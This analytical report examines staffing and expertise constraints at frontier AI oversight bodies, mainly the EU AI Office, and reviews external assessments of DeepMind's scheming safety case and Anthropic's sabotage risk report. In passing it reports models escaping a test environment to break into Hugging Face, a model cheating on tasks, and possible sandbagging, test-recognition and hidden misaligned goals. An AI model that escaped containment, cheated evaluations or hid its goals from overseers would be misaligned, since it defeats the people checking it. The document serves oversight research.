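# Which parts of frontier AI oversight are limited by labor, and which by expert judgment?

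## What do overseers of frontier AI do, and what can hold them back?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Governments that oversee it try to learn what these models can do, what harm they could cause, and whether the companies building them follow the rules. The public bodies that do this work are new. Britain launched its AI Security Institute in 2023, the European Union set up its AI Office in 2024, and the United States runs a small testing centre inside the Department of Commerce.

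The bodies that oversee frontier AI probably have too few staff, as people who worry about them mostly say, but that complaint covers several different shortages. One office may lack the hours to read everything that companies send in. Another may have plenty of readers but only two people who can tell whether a test for bioweapons risk means anything. A third may pay for an excellent technical study that nobody in charge understands well enough to act on. Hiring ten more readers or buying AI tools that read helps the first office but does very little for the other two.

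### Five kinds of work

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the Commission advertised for more staff there, and the job descriptions in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describe the daily work in concrete terms. The work falls into five functions.

Document review means reading what developers submit and checking whether it meets their obligations. A reviewer might read a company's report on a new model and look for safety claims that the attached test results don't support. Monitoring means following models, companies and incidents over time. Someone has to notice, for example, when a company promises more details about an incident by Friday and never sends them. Evaluation design means devising tests, such as one that measures how far a model can get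 through a cyberattack without human help.

Threat assessment means deciding which dangers deserve attention. For example, assessors ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, who that person would be, and which steps the model would make easier. In enforcement, the Commission uses what the Office has learned to decide whether to tell the company to add a safeguard, make it withdraw the model, or take no action.

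Each function has routine steps and hard ones, and the Commission already splits the two kinds of step between different kinds of staff. Its paralegals, who need a post-secondary diploma and two years of relevant experience, gather and organise evidence and give it a preliminary review. Its technology specialists, who may work on the same cases, include people who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model.

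### What the AI Office can compel

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, explains in its guide to the Act. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

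For the first year, the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel them to, under powers set out in the legal text on its website. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents a company had to draw up and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access up to and including source code and appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

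Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these orders requests for measures. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so someone has to decide whether the test results meet that standard.

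The Commission can enforce all of this with fines. Article 101 caps them at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a company that withholds documents or refuses access to its model. Article 101 has no lower cap for those two offences, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1%. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, cut or raise the fine.

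The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. The AI Office soon used the mildest of those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers in the EU. He adds that companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions. Staff at the Office now have to read every answer.

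The Office also gets expertise from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to test models and which ones to class as risky, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue a formal alert about a model by simple majority. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the Office may refuse.

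On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Much of the expertise for this threat assessment came from people with jobs elsewhere.

### How many people do it

Several figures for the Office's size are in circulation, and they're easy to mix up because they count different things.

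Two of the staff counts cover the whole Office. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff, a figure already current in autumn 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave a newer figure of more than 140 in a reply to the European Parliament some time before August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But both counts include staff in units for robotics, health and promoting AI in European industry, and these units don't supervise frontier models.

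Two units do most of that work, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. They had 71 people between them just before the new powers took effect, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Virkkunen said the safety unit alone had over 40. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 for the unit that evaluates models, presumably the same one. The small difference could be due to vacancies or to who counts as staff.

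The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts across the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, mentions 38 additional people, which looks like the same recruitment. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, projects about 165 people for the whole Office with those posts filled. That projection seems to add 40 to the old count of 125. Adding 40 to Virkkunen's count of 140 would give about 180.

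The EU AI Office has 71 people working on frontier AI, roughly 40 of them in the safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 for at least 200 in the two units. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Neither figure specifies which kind of staff the Office lacks, and that seems to be the problem. In autumn 2025 Transformer found the Office offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 to people who could earn seven figures at an AI company. It could hire only EU citizens, and hiring took months. These obstacles hinder the hiring of model-testing specialists far more than the hiring of paralegals, so a bigger budget for posts could give the Office more staff but no more experts.

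### Bodies that test but can't compel

The UK AI Security Institute studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models and tests models itself. It is much larger than the European units. In August 2025, the latest count in Transformer's comparison, it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. It could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It had no law like the AI Act behind it, so its testing depends on developers' agreement.

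The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses new models for the federal government and works on standards for measuring them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny" in November and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The Future of Life Institute's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* says that the AI Office can make a company correct its conduct, while the British and American institutes can't.

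In the United States, the states hold some of the power to compel developers. In November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for large frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A separate state office registers the developers and will oversee their incident reports.

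This changes which of the five functions a body has to staff. The British and American institutes need people who can design tests and judge threats, but they don't make the kind of enforcement decisions the Commission does. They pass their findings to developers and other parts of government, who decide how to act on them.

### Hours, judgment and the ability to learn

Labor, one of the three constraints, means hours of competent work that someone can specify beforehand and check afterwards. Suppose twenty companies answer the same forty questions, and the Office wants a table of which answers are missing. A careful newcomer could fill it in from written instructions, and a supervisor could check a sample. Work is labor-bound when it is held up by a shortage of these hours. A task must meet both conditions to count as labor. Anyone can write "assess whether this risk analysis is sound" on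 a task sheet, but the task doesn't count if only an expert can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

Tacit judgment is skill in deciding well that comes from experience and that nobody can fully write down. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, you can recognize a friend's face in a crowd of a thousand and still be unable to explain how. Similarly, when an experienced tester reads the record of a model failing a task and suspects that the model could have passed, she may well be right before she can explain why.

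Polanyi's phrase is too broad, however. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separated knowledge that happens to be unwritten from knowledge that people learn only by taking part in a practice. People leave much of their know-how unwritten because they want to keep it secret or don't realize that others lack it, but they could write it down with some effort. Other knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. Collins uses cycling as an example. Engineers can describe how to balance a bicycle and build a machine that does it, but riding in traffic depends on local habits of giving way and catching a driver's eye, which newcomers learn by riding there.

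Collins had come to the subject in the 1970s by studying physicists who tried to build a new type of laser. None of the teams he studied got one working from published papers alone. The teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

Both sorts of knowledge exist in an oversight office. A senior reviewer could easily list in a memo the details a given company habitually leaves out of its reports. It is much harder to write down what counts as convincing evidence that a model *can't* do something dangerous, since the specialists who argue about it keep revising their view as models change. The Commission's recruiters seem to recognise the difference, because they want legal officers with both a law degree and "hands-on experience" of checking compliance or running investigations. Work is judgment-bound when it has to wait for the few people with this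 kind of experience, even if many others are free to help.

Absorptive capacity is the ability of an organisation as a whole to recognise the value of new information, take it in and use it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which examines why some firms profit from outside research and others don't. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. People learn by building on existing knowledge, so a firm with no chemists gets little from a breakthrough in chemistry. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and also helps it understand research done elsewhere. If it stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may later fail to recognise valuable new work there.

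Cohen and Levinthal also held that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members' knowledge, because somebody has to pass what one person understands to the people who can use it. They were writing about firms, and whether public agencies learn in the same way is an empirical question. In an oversight body, the safety unit could write a correct and alarming report, but the officials who must approve a demand for access might not be able to tell it from the routine ones, and so do nothing. The work would then be absorption-bound, and adding another specialist to the safety unit would produce more correct reports without helping officials recognise which ones require action.

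In this report, a resource is the *binding* constraint when more of it would improve the work and more of the other resources wouldn't. The binding constraint can change from one step of a task to the next.

Overseers can also be held back by a lack of access, which none of the three covers. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that EU enforcement was legally unclear in this case, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. More staff at the AI Office would not have resolved that doubt. The British and American institutes see only what companies agree to show them, and even a skilled tester can't examine a model's inner workings through a standard connection. Lack of access can be mistaken for lack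 of expertise because both produce inconclusive reports, but fixing a lack of access requires a change in the law or a better agreement with the developer.

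## How can one tell which constraint binds?

An office that lacks readers and one that lacks specialists look much alike from outside, since both publish late and act rarely. To tell them apart, one can imagine adding one resource at a time and ask whether the work would improve.

Economists who advise developing countries reason in a similar way. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving governments long lists of reforms and advised starting with the obstacle that slows growth most. That may not be the obstacle that looks largest. If a country's businesses see little worth investing in, for example, it might gain almost nothing by abolishing even a heavy tax on foreign borrowing. Santos and Hani (2021) applied the method to skills in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. They point out that Thailand in 2005 had only reached the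 level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. Schooling was therefore probably not what Ghana's economy lacked most.

### Three thought experiments

One can tell by asking whether an oversight office would get more done with ten more competent generalists, meaning careful people who can follow written instructions but have never tested a model. The work is labor-bound if company documents are piling up unread, because the new hires could start reading them. But if the staff have read everything and the files are waiting for one specialist's opinion, more readers would only add to her backlog, and the office is limited by expert judgment.

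If files are waiting for someone who can say whether a test result means anything, two more senior specialists would raise the office's output, and the work is judgment-bound. But specialists can also read documents, so two more would help even an office that is only short of readers, at a much higher price. The thought experiment therefore has to assume that the new specialists do only the work that requires a specialist.

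One test is whether decisions would change if the number of sound findings doubled. Suppose the safety unit sends its superiors eight well-founded warnings a quarter instead of four. If they still act on only two, more testing won't help, and the work may be absorption-bound. But they may understand all eight and decline to act on the other six for political reasons. Asking them to explain a warning in their own words would help distinguish the two cases.

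An office can answer no to all three questions. It may lack access to the model, or it may simply have no backlog.

Santos and Hani also list several signs that can be checked without hiring anyone. Scarce skills are expensive, though public pay scales can hide this. The EU AI Office can't compete with AI companies on pay, so its trouble filling posts is better evidence of a shortage than the salaries it pays. People also work around a shortage. The Commission's panel of outside experts may be one workaround, although governments also appoint outsiders for their independence. Finally, activities that rely heavily on the scarce resource become rare. An office short of specialists would complete many checks for missing documents and few evaluations of models.

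### One team's month

The same reasoning works with numbers. Take an invented team that reviews developers' safety reports. Each review needs 70 hours of labor and 30 hours of expert time. The team has 350 labor hours and 240 expert hours a month, and the officials it reports to can take up 10 reviews a month. Its useful output is the smallest of three figures:

- labor hours divided by labor hours per review: 350 ÷ 70 = 5
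- expert hours divided by expert hours per review: 240 ÷ 30 = 8
- reviews that decision-makers can take up: 10

Labor limits the team to 5 reviews. Its experts spend 150 hours on them and have 90 hours left. Hiring about two generalists would add the 210 labor hours needed to reach 8 reviews. The experts would then have no time left for more, so if the team hired ten generalists, about eight of them would have nothing to do.

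Economists call this a Leontief model. Inputs combine in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another.

Now suppose an AI tool cuts the labor per review from 70 hours to 7. Experts may have to spend 10 more hours per review checking its output. The table gives the results for this team and for one with 1,000 labor hours but the same experts and officials.

| Team and tool | Reviews the labor allows | Reviews the experts allow | Reviews completed |
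|---|---|---|---|
| 350 labor hours, no AI | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 350 labor hours, AI | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 350 labor hours, AI that experts must check | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 labor hours, no AI | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 labor hours, AI | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 labor hours, AI that experts must check | 142 | 6 | 6 |

A tenfold saving in labor raises the smaller team's output by only 60%, because the experts run out of time. If they have to check the AI's work, most of that gain disappears. The richer team was already completing eight reviews a month, so it gains nothing from the tool and loses two of those reviews if its experts must check the output. The tool is equally accurate for both teams, so no test of the tool alone would show that it helps one team and hurts the other.

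If the officials could take up only 4 reviews a month, each team would produce 4 useful reviews a month, with or without AI, and the rest would go unused.

### What checking costs

The 10 hours of checking depend on how long one check takes and how often the AI's work fails it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides the time for one check by the AI's chance of success, since every failure means another attempt and another check. If a check takes 8 hours and the AI succeeds four times in five, checking takes 10 hours per review on average. If the AI succeeds only two times in five, checking takes 20 hours. Each review then needs 50 expert hours, and the smaller team completes fewer than 5 a month, which is worse than having no AI. The AI helps that team only if checking takes less than 18 hours per review.

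Checking reduces the number of reviews only when it uses the resource that is already short. If generalists could do the checking, the 10 hours would come out of the labor that the AI has just freed, and both teams would stay at 8 reviews.

A person can do fewer checks by letting the AI carry out several steps in a row and checking only the end result. Demirer and colleagues show that this can make it worthwhile to give the AI even a step that it does badly. In their example, the middle of three steps takes a person 6 units of time, and the AI gets it right in only 30% of attempts. Even so, giving all three steps to the AI takes 15.6 units in total, against 35.4 when each step is assigned separately to whichever of the two would take less time. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which takes a person 25 units and which the AI nearly always gets right.

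This works because, in the model, the final check reveals whether anything went wrong along the way. Overseers often can't rely on such a check. If an AI overlooks a worrying test result in an appendix, its summary will still look complete, and a reviewer who reads only the summary won't notice the omission. To catch it, she has to read the appendix herself, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her.

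Longer chains of steps also fail more often. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that, if errors are independent, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, a person would have to check after every 22 steps, or after every 4 if the AI's accuracy were 95%.

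An office under pressure can skip the checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many organisations will, because automating work keeps getting cheaper while the experts who could verify it stay scarce. In the example, skipping the checks would raise the number of reviews from 6 to 8, but nobody would notice the extra errors until one caused a problem.

### Hours per review

The time a single review takes follows a different rule. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 10, so a review that took 100 hours now takes 37, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if an AI did the labor instantly, the review would still take 30 hours of expert time, or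 40 hours in total if checking adds 10.

Amdahl's law is the right tool when an official needs one answer quickly, for instance after a serious incident, but a poor guide to how many reviews a team completes. The richer team also cuts each review from 100 hours to 37, and it still completes 8 a month.

Liang extends Amdahl's argument to people who direct AI agents. They have to specify the task, break it into pieces, check the results and correct the mistakes, and Liang argues that this work grows in proportion to the size of the job. Better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but a job twice as large still takes twice the effort. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Liang admits, and it can fail where a machine can check the output. For example, software can confirm that a company has filled in every section of a form, but nobody has a comparable test for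 whether the risk analysis in a section is sound.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

A real review consists of many small steps whose order matters, rather than a block of 70 hours followed by a block of 30. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, every AI step needs its own check, and it is cheapest to use no AI at all. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and AI does them. An office might therefore gain more by reordering the steps in its reviews than by buying a better tool.

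It also matters whether the same people do both kinds of work. Suppose an office has no generalists, so its specialists do all their own reading. They have 500 hours a month between them, and each review takes 100 hours, so they complete 5. If AI does most of the reading, they have time for 13. This office gains far more than either team in the table, because the AI frees expert hours instead of labor hours.

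Automating the reading may eventually make expert judgment slower or less reliable, because people often get better at one task by doing a related one. *Workflows and Automation* shows in a theoretical model that automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. A specialist who has read fifty safety reports has probably learned what a weak one looks like. If she stops reading them, the judgment that now takes her 30 hours may gradually come to take 35.

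The model counts reviews but doesn't measure their quality. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, examines work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step sharply lowers the quality of the whole. If two steps score 0.9 and a third scores 0.5, the result scores about 0.4. In their model, when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. So AI could improve an office's reviews without increasing their number, and a count of reviews would not show the benefit.

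The binding constraint can also change when someone relaxes it. The specialists who do their own reading could complete 13 reviews with AI, but the officials can take up only 10, so the officials' capacity becomes the limit. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the same shift in science, where AI has made hypotheses easy to generate and laboratories now struggle to test them all.

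The amount of work changes too. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, calls AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in AI's growing capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight, the oversight people achieve, and the oversight needed. The gap between the last two is what matters, and it can widen even while an office improves. If an office goes from reviewing 5 reports a month to 8, but 9 arrive, its backlog still grows every month.

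The most serious objection to the model is that labor can sometimes replace judgment. An expert often knows which few options are worth trying. If trying an option takes few resources and a computer can score the result, one can try thousands without much of that skill. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this by generating many candidate algorithms, keeping those that score best and building the next round from them. An overseer could similarly run thousands of variations of a prompt to see whether any gets past a model's safeguards. If such a search cut the expert time per review from 30 hours to 20, the experts in the example could handle 12 reviews instead of 8.

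But someone has to choose the score, and a high score may not mean much. In materials science, AlphaEvolve's best candidates remain unconfirmed until a laboratory has made and measured them. Search replaces the skill of knowing where to look, but helps much less with recognising what one has found. Whether AI will also learn to do that is a separate question.

### What researchers have measured

The division into labor, judgment and absorption is a tool for analysis. No published study appears to have measured the three constraints across a regulator of frontier AI, and the closest research measures other things. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU AI Office may lack expertise in AI agents, partly by noting that METR, an organisation that evaluates models, has 30 staff for a much narrower job. Like the staffing targets others have proposed for the Office, that comparison doesn't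 show which kind of staff is missing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries' policies on resources and expertise. It gives top marks for dedicated funding and a requirement to include technical, legal and ethical experts, so a country could earn them even if every post were vacant.

Research on other kinds of regulation has the same gap. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation rules around the world, has no consistent data on regulators' staffing, expertise or caseloads, and recommends collecting such data for its 2027 update.

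An oversight office could learn more from its own records if they show how many hours each step takes, how long files wait and for whom, and which findings led to a decision. Comparing output before and after a hiring round would be less reliable. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* can't separate the effect of added capacity from that of new laws, because both arrived in the same period. The AI Office will have the same problem, because its new recruits are due to start in 2027, soon after its new powers took effect.

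## How much of document review can AI take over?

Document review looks like the easiest of the five functions to hand to AI, since so much of it is reading. The AI Office's reading load has grown quickly since August 2026. Its first formal requests to companies were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

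More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the same total for all the requests, so the safety questions probably went to a smaller group. Some of the answers take a minute to check, such as whether a company has published the summary of its training data. Judging whether a company's security would stop a determined thief is much harder.

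The EU's AI Office also receives longer documents. Many developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps them show they are meeting the AI Act's requirements. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), those who sign the Code's safety chapter must send the Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The Office also receives unsolicited submissions through the channels it has opened for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

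### Six steps

Suppose a company reports that its model can't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and cites test results in Appendix C. A reviewer examines this claim in six steps. One is to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument for it.

| Step | What the reviewer does with the claim | What usually limits the step |
|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | Confirms that Appendix C exists and contains results | Labor |
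| Extracting claims | Copies out the claim with its conditions, such as "without internet access" | Labor |
| Finding inconsistencies | Notices that the appendix covers an earlier version of the model | Mostly labor |
| Tracing claims to evidence | Reads the results and decides how far they support the claim | Labor to find them, judgment to rate them |
| Finding defeaters | Points out that the test had written questions but no laboratory work | Judgment |
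| Weighing the whole | Decides whether the remaining doubts are serious enough to act on | Judgment, then absorption when officials must decide |

No one has timed these steps in a real oversight office. But two outside groups reviewed developers' safety arguments in early 2026 and described their work in enough detail to show which parts were difficult.

### What a checklist can find

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

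DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people monitor it. DeepMind tested the model for both abilities and concluded that they were too weak to make it dangerous. If that is right, nobody has to prove that the model's aims are good.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six outsiders examined the safety case. Each worked on it about a day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the whole group. They knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise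 had little contact with the reviewers.

The reviewers needed only a list of what a safety case should contain to make many of their findings. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use inside DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't specify which tools, memory and safeguards came with the model, or which events would invalidate the safety case.

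The wording was also inconsistent. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but in the abstract it wrote that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so. The diagram covered all severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the text was about scheming.

A careful generalist with the right checklist could find all of this, and a current language model probably could too. Experts still have to write the checklist. The reviewers took theirs from guidance that safety engineers had developed in other industries. But an office can write its checklist once and use it on every file, with occasional updates.

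This kind of check can save expert hours as well as labor, because specialists don't have to spend weeks filling gaps in a file that AI flags as incomplete on the first day. The reviewers spent part of their four person-months producing material DeepMind hadn't published, such as an analysis of how harm could occur and an eleven-component model of the deployed system. They write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. The AI Office could do that with its Article 91 powers.

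Tracing the citations took more skill. DeepMind cited expert consensus for its premise that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. One of the two papers it cited also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model finding a way to score well without doing the task properly. An AI tool could find that passage in seconds, but someone then has to decide how much of the premise still holds. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the papers supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

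### What took experience

DeepMind also assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and therefore that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers disputed the claim about people by citing two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that placed over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

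Nobody at Knight Capital or CrowdStrike had to hide anything. They had access to an important system, and the usual controls failed. Only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind may also have meant deliberate sabotage, but if a disastrous change can get through review by accident, a saboteur may not need much stealth.

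The CrowdStrike outage was front-page news, and a language model would probably mention it if asked for cases in which ordinary staff caused enormous damage. It was harder to see that DeepMind's argument depended on this premise and that an accident with no AI in it could refute the premise. AI can make it easy to produce candidate objections, but an expert still has to pick out the few that would change the conclusion, which takes longer with 200 candidates than with 20.

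The reviewers listed 20 defeaters of their own, and DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them in its paper. Collecting those ten required only careful reading. Some of the others required knowledge of how companies use AI. For example, a model with little situational awareness might still do damage if its instructions contained internal details or its access was too broad.

They also built three arguments for the opposite conclusion, that DeepMind's case didn't justify deployment:

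- Tests of behaviour can't establish that a dangerous ability is absent, particularly if the model might be underperforming on purpose.
- Supervising AI isn't like supervising employees, because AI works faster, on a larger scale, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.
- Industries such as aviation and nuclear power don't rely on testing the product alone. They also examine the organisation that makes it.

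Readers find these problems by knowing how similar arguments have failed elsewhere, not by comparing one page of the document with another. The reviewers noticed that when each of them first read the safety case alone, those with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance spotted more of the problems. This observation covers only six people and has no published scores, so I wouldn't put much weight on it alone.

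Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence more systematically. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They didn't publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about construct validity, meaning whether the tests measured the right thing. They found the exercise's outputs "not directly useful", but doing it made them look at the evidence from several angles, a benefit they would have missed if an AI had done it for them.

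The reviewers were deliberately harsh. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they held what may have been only a research paper to the standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind may also have had some of the missing material in its own files.

### Answers that only the developer has

The other group, METR, had much better access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and could question Anthropic's staff directly. It examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined this as the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model inserting hidden weaknesses into code or poisoning its successors' training data.

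METR graded 15 claims on whether Anthropic had provided adequate information and whether the reasoning was sound. The possible grades were "sufficient", "significant issues" (which create real uncertainty but do not overturn the report's main conclusion) and "critical issues" (which would make METR disagree with that conclusion). METR also recorded whether it agreed with each claim.

METR rated the information sufficient for all 14 claims that it graded on this point. It found significant issues in the reasoning for 7 of the 15 claims, but no critical issues. It agreed with 10 claims, mostly agreed with 4, and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A completeness check would have found almost nothing wrong with this report, and the reviewers would still have had most of their work to do.

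METR had two main disagreements with Anthropic:

- **The evidence that the model's goals were safe.** Much of it came from artificial scenarios, and METR thought that the model might recognise them as tests. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, against 5 for the previous model, though it hadn't checked the two in the same way.
- **The evidence about what the model could do.** Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to argue that the model's abilities were limited. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new ones.

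The survey shows which part of document review is labor and which part requires expert judgment. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to its system card, a separate document about the model's tests, three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Software that compares two documents could find this discrepancy. METR added that the follow-up itself might have put pressure on the five, and that point requires judgment because it is a guess about how people behave when their employer asks them to reconsider.

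METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its assessment. Anthropic had scanned its training environments to see whether they rewarded the model for seeking power. METR first saw a significant issue with the information about these scans, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results. METR also learned that the scans had failed on 4% of the environments. Anthropic had people check those environments, which seemed no worse than the others.

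Private answers fully resolved three other issues. For example, METR asked whether the model reasons openly about cheating when it cheats on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that it generally does.

In one answer, Anthropic told METR that its test of how well the model completes hidden tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

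An AI with only the public report could not have settled these points, but it could have drafted many of the questions and tracked which ones Anthropic had answered. Getting the answers depends on access. METR had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though METR reports rewording only one minor issue. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also envisages agreements to share risk information while protecting sensitive material. The Commission is better placed than METR to get answers because it can compel them.

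The exchange took about three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones as a result. In the end, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. So part of the evidence for its final judgment came from outside the documents Anthropic had submitted.

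### How well AI reviews documents

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested AI directly on this kind of work. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four published assurance cases (a category that includes safety cases) from the car industry, medicine and computing. The models applied four criteria from an engineering standard, which lists them in order of increasing difficulty.

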